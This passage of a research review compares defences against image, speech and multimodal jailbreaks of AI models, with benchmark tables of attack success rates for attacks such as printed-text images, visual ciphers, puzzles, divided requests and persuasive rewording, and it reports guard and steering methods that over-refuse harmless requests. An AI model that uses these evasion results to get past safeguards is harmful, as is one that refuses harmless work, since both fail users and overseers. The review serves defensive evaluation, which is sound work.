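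Whether either defence is worth using depends on the type of attack. Against direct speech, the guard lowered harmful answers by 2.7 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 13.6. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that is about five mistaken refusals for every harmful answer prevented, compared with about four for the instruction. Against narrative framing, the guard prevented more harmful answers than it added mistaken refusals, while for the instruction the two numbers were almost equal. Real users send far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so in a real product both defences would add more mistaken refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

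Delay was a minor problem. The guard took 0.14 seconds per request, but it saved time overall on requests that every model rejected, because a blocked request never reaches the model. Those requests took 1.3 seconds on average with the guard and 2.1 without it, excluding the time spent grading replies. The instruction made the models faster by shortening their replies. These averages cover different requests under each defence, so they are only a rough guide.

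For images, Hu and colleagues found that adding a safety instruction raised LLaVA-1.5's share of safe replies on VLSBench from 6.6% to 44.5%. They tested it on 500 risky items and no harmless ones, so it is unknown whether the instruction also causes over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. The AOR-Bench researchers used an instruction to reduce over-refusal in voice models, asking them to work out the background situation before answering.

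### Safety training on pictures and speech

Text-only safety training helps, but it usually doesn't prevent all unsafe replies. On VLSBench, where the typed question doesn't reveal the danger, the larger LLaVA-1.5 model gave safe replies to 8.7% of the items before any added training. Training on written examples raised this to 14.7%, compared with 28.0% for training on examples with pictures.

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, which Hu and colleagues also measured. Qwen2-VL became safest on VLSBench after training on examples with pictures, but its score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, fell from 53.8 to 30.3. Text-only training lowered it to 46.5. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, text-only training lowered the score more, from 50.1 to 43.8, compared with 47.0 after training with pictures.

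*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that safety learned from text stays inactive when an attack arrives in an image. This doesn't hold in general, since text-only training made Qwen2-VL much safer on VLSBench. The paper compares training on threat-related images, on text and on a mixture of both. Images alone worked best on every model, with attack success rates 4 to 7 points lower than for the mixture. The paper suggests that the explicit refusals in the mixture competed with the more general caution learned from the images.

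Models may also receive combinations of media other than images with text. *Omni-SafetyBench* tests training on two text-only and two image-text datasets, along with three methods that change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Training on image-text data generally worked better than those three methods, but it gave poor protection for other combinations.

Current models are weakest on these combinations. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 3.9% of the requests it understood when they came in a single form, such as text or speech alone, and to 28.8% when a picture or video, speech and text carried the request together. Converting the training examples into more forms helped less, for the same amount of data, as the combinations became more complex.

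Speech has had less of this work, although training on spoken safety examples did teach NemotronLabs VoiceChat to refuse plain harmful requests.

Developers can also train the image encoder to resist small pixel changes while keeping its output for ordinary pictures the same. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) surveys work on this defence. This training could protect against optimised pictures, but it would not help with a clearly printed question, which the encoder already reads correctly.

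#### Later training can undo the protection

A business that adapts a model to its own needs may weaken its refusals by accident. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested this by training two models further on the same harmless questions, either as recordings or as transcripts. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on a quarter of the recordings raised the jailbreak success rate on one set of harmful requests from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training it on the transcripts lowered the rate to 2.1%.

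Qwen2.5-Omni mostly showed the opposite pattern, with further training on text doing more damage than training on audio. The researchers attribute this to how each model connects its encoder to the language model. In Audio Flamingo 3, speech lies far from the region where the language model learned to refuse. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text lie closer together, so further training on text disturbs the refusals more directly. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two models, but a developer who adapts a voice model should repeat the safety tests in both text and audio.

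### Steering the model's internal states

Steering modifies a model's internal vectors while it runs, without changing its weights. MARS, a steering method from D'Incà and colleagues, uses refusal directions learned from text. It adds almost no computation but requires access to the model's internals.

MARS raised the refusal rate on the HADES image attacks from 17.9% to 59.2% for Gemma 3 and from 62.0% to 98.3% for Qwen3-VL. Accuracy on MMMU changed by at most 0.1 points in four of the five models, but fell from 50.8% to 38.2% in the fifth, Qwen3.5. The paper attributes this drop to "modest over-refusal", but losing a quarter of the correct answers would be a serious problem for most users.

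The researchers also tested SASA, which trains a classifier on the model's internal states and replaces answers classified as unsafe with refusals. On Gemma 3, SASA refused 100% of the HADES attacks, but it also refused to caption 71.1% of safe images. On Qwen3-VL, it refused every HADES attack and only 2.5% of the safe images, but only 20.1% of the unsafe ones. Testing with HADES alone would have missed both the excessive refusals on Gemma 3 and the failure to refuse most unsafe images on Qwen3-VL.

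### Filters on the answer

An output classifier checks the model's answer and blocks it if it breaks a rule, whatever form the request took. The user either has to wait for the check to finish or may see part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it.

Peng and colleagues tested two output filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, and three defensive instructions they adapted from earlier work on text and images. They compared these defences on the 12 audio-language models in JALMBench. The table gives attack success rates, and the average covers plain speech and eight kinds of attack.

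| Defence | Type | Average | Plain speech | Persuasive rewording, 40 versions | AdvWave, up to 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.7% | 21.5% | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output filter | 35.7% | 0.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Azure | Output filter | 43.1% | 12.6% | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| AdaShield | Instruction | 34.1% | 9.4% | 57.2% | 75.9% |
| FigStep | Instruction | 40.5% | 9.2% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
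| JailbreakBench | Instruction | 43.7% | 11.9% | 82.5% | 84.4% |

The best instruction, AdaShield, lowered the average by 19.6 percentage points, and the best filter, Llama Guard 3, lowered it by 18.0. Unlike AdaShield, Llama Guard 3 stopped almost every harmful answer to a plain spoken request, but AdaShield did much better against persuasive rewording. An operator could use both, although nobody tested the combination here.

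Neither defence stopped a persistent attacker, but attacks that still succeeded needed on average 118.6% more attempts with Llama Guard 3 and 63.8% more with AdaShield.

Peng and colleagues used 455 spoken multiple-choice questions to measure how much the defences reduce accuracy. AdaShield lowered it by up to 6.3%, while the filters had little effect, so the researchers recommend filters for products. But this test is too easy for a filter, because the questions cover general knowledge and few of the answers would contain anything a filter might mistake for harm. A fairer test would use harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

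#### A small guard on the visual cipher

Azulay and colleagues also favour output filters. They tested Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a small guard model with about 600 million parameters, on replies to their visual cipher, which encodes a request in symbols and includes a key. The filter flagged most replies that fully answered a harmful request and rarely flagged refusals. The researchers attributed its misses partly to its small size and partly to mistakes by the judges that had labelled the replies.

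This is encouraging, but the test was small, covering only one of the four attacks and leaving out partial answers. The safe replies were all refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the test gives little evidence of how often the guard would block a useful answer to a harmless question. The cipher also makes the guard's task easier, because the model writes out the decoded request before answering it. In the paper-crane example, the reply would begin with the question that the policy forbids. A reply that never names its subject might be harder to judge.

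### Fifteen defences against image attacks

In OmniSafeBench-MM, the broadest comparison for images, Jia and colleagues tested 13 defences on GPT-4o and two more on LLaVA-1.5, using the same four attacks. The attacks fill the picture with distracting smaller images, print the request in the picture (FigStep), encode the request as a puzzle, or divide it between the picture and the text. The table shows attack success rates on GPT-4o for nine of the defences.

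| Defence | What it does | Distracting images | Printed words | Puzzle | Divided request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| AdaShield-S | Adds a warning | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| Uniguard | Cleans the input | 3.5% | 6.3% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| ECSO | Replaces the picture with a caption | 13.2% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| LlavaGuard | Checks the input | 21.4% | 9.2% | 56.3% | 12.1% |
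| Llama Guard 4 | Checks the input | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
| QGuard | Checks the input | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | Checks and rewrites the answer | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Checks the answer | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% |
| ShieldLM | Checks the answer | 21.1% | 9.1% | 56.3% | 7.2% |

No defence was best against all four attacks. Averaged over them, QGuard and MLLM-Protector did best, at 5.6% and 5.9%, compared with 25.5% without a defence. LlavaGuard lowered the average by less than one percentage point. Llama Guard 4 recognised divided requests very well but was nearly useless against the other attacks. A guard can evidently do well on ordinary harmful pictures and still miss a disguised request.

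The output filters did surprisingly poorly, given that they check the finished answer. ShieldLM missed almost every successful puzzle attack. (The paper's summary puts ShieldLM's success rates at about 8% to 21%, which doesn't match the paper's detailed results.) Part of the reason may be that the filters and the paper use different thresholds for harm. Jia and colleagues count an answer as a successful jailbreak if it scores at least 3 out of 10 for harm, fits the request and gives enough detail. A filter with a higher threshold for harm would let many such answers through.

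A larger gap in the comparison is that it doesn't report how often any of the 15 defences refuses harmless requests or how much delay it adds. QGuard's 0.1% on the puzzle could mean that it detected the hidden request, or equally that it blocks anything that looks like a puzzle, including a harmless one about folding a paper boat. Testing it on some harmless puzzles would show which explanation is right with little effort.

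The two defences on LLaVA-1.5 change the model itself. One trains it further on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with pictures that Zong and colleagues compiled. This lowered the success rate of printed requests from 15.5% to zero and of divided requests from 20.2% to 1.2%. The other, CoCa, compares the model's word probabilities with and without a safety instruction and uses the difference to adjust each word of the answer. It lowered the rate for divided requests to 0.3%, but calculating both sets of probabilities takes extra computation. The puzzle and the distracting images succeeded less than 1% of the time without either defence, probably because LLaVA-1.5 could seldom follow them, so the test can't show whether these defences would stop such attacks on a more capable model.
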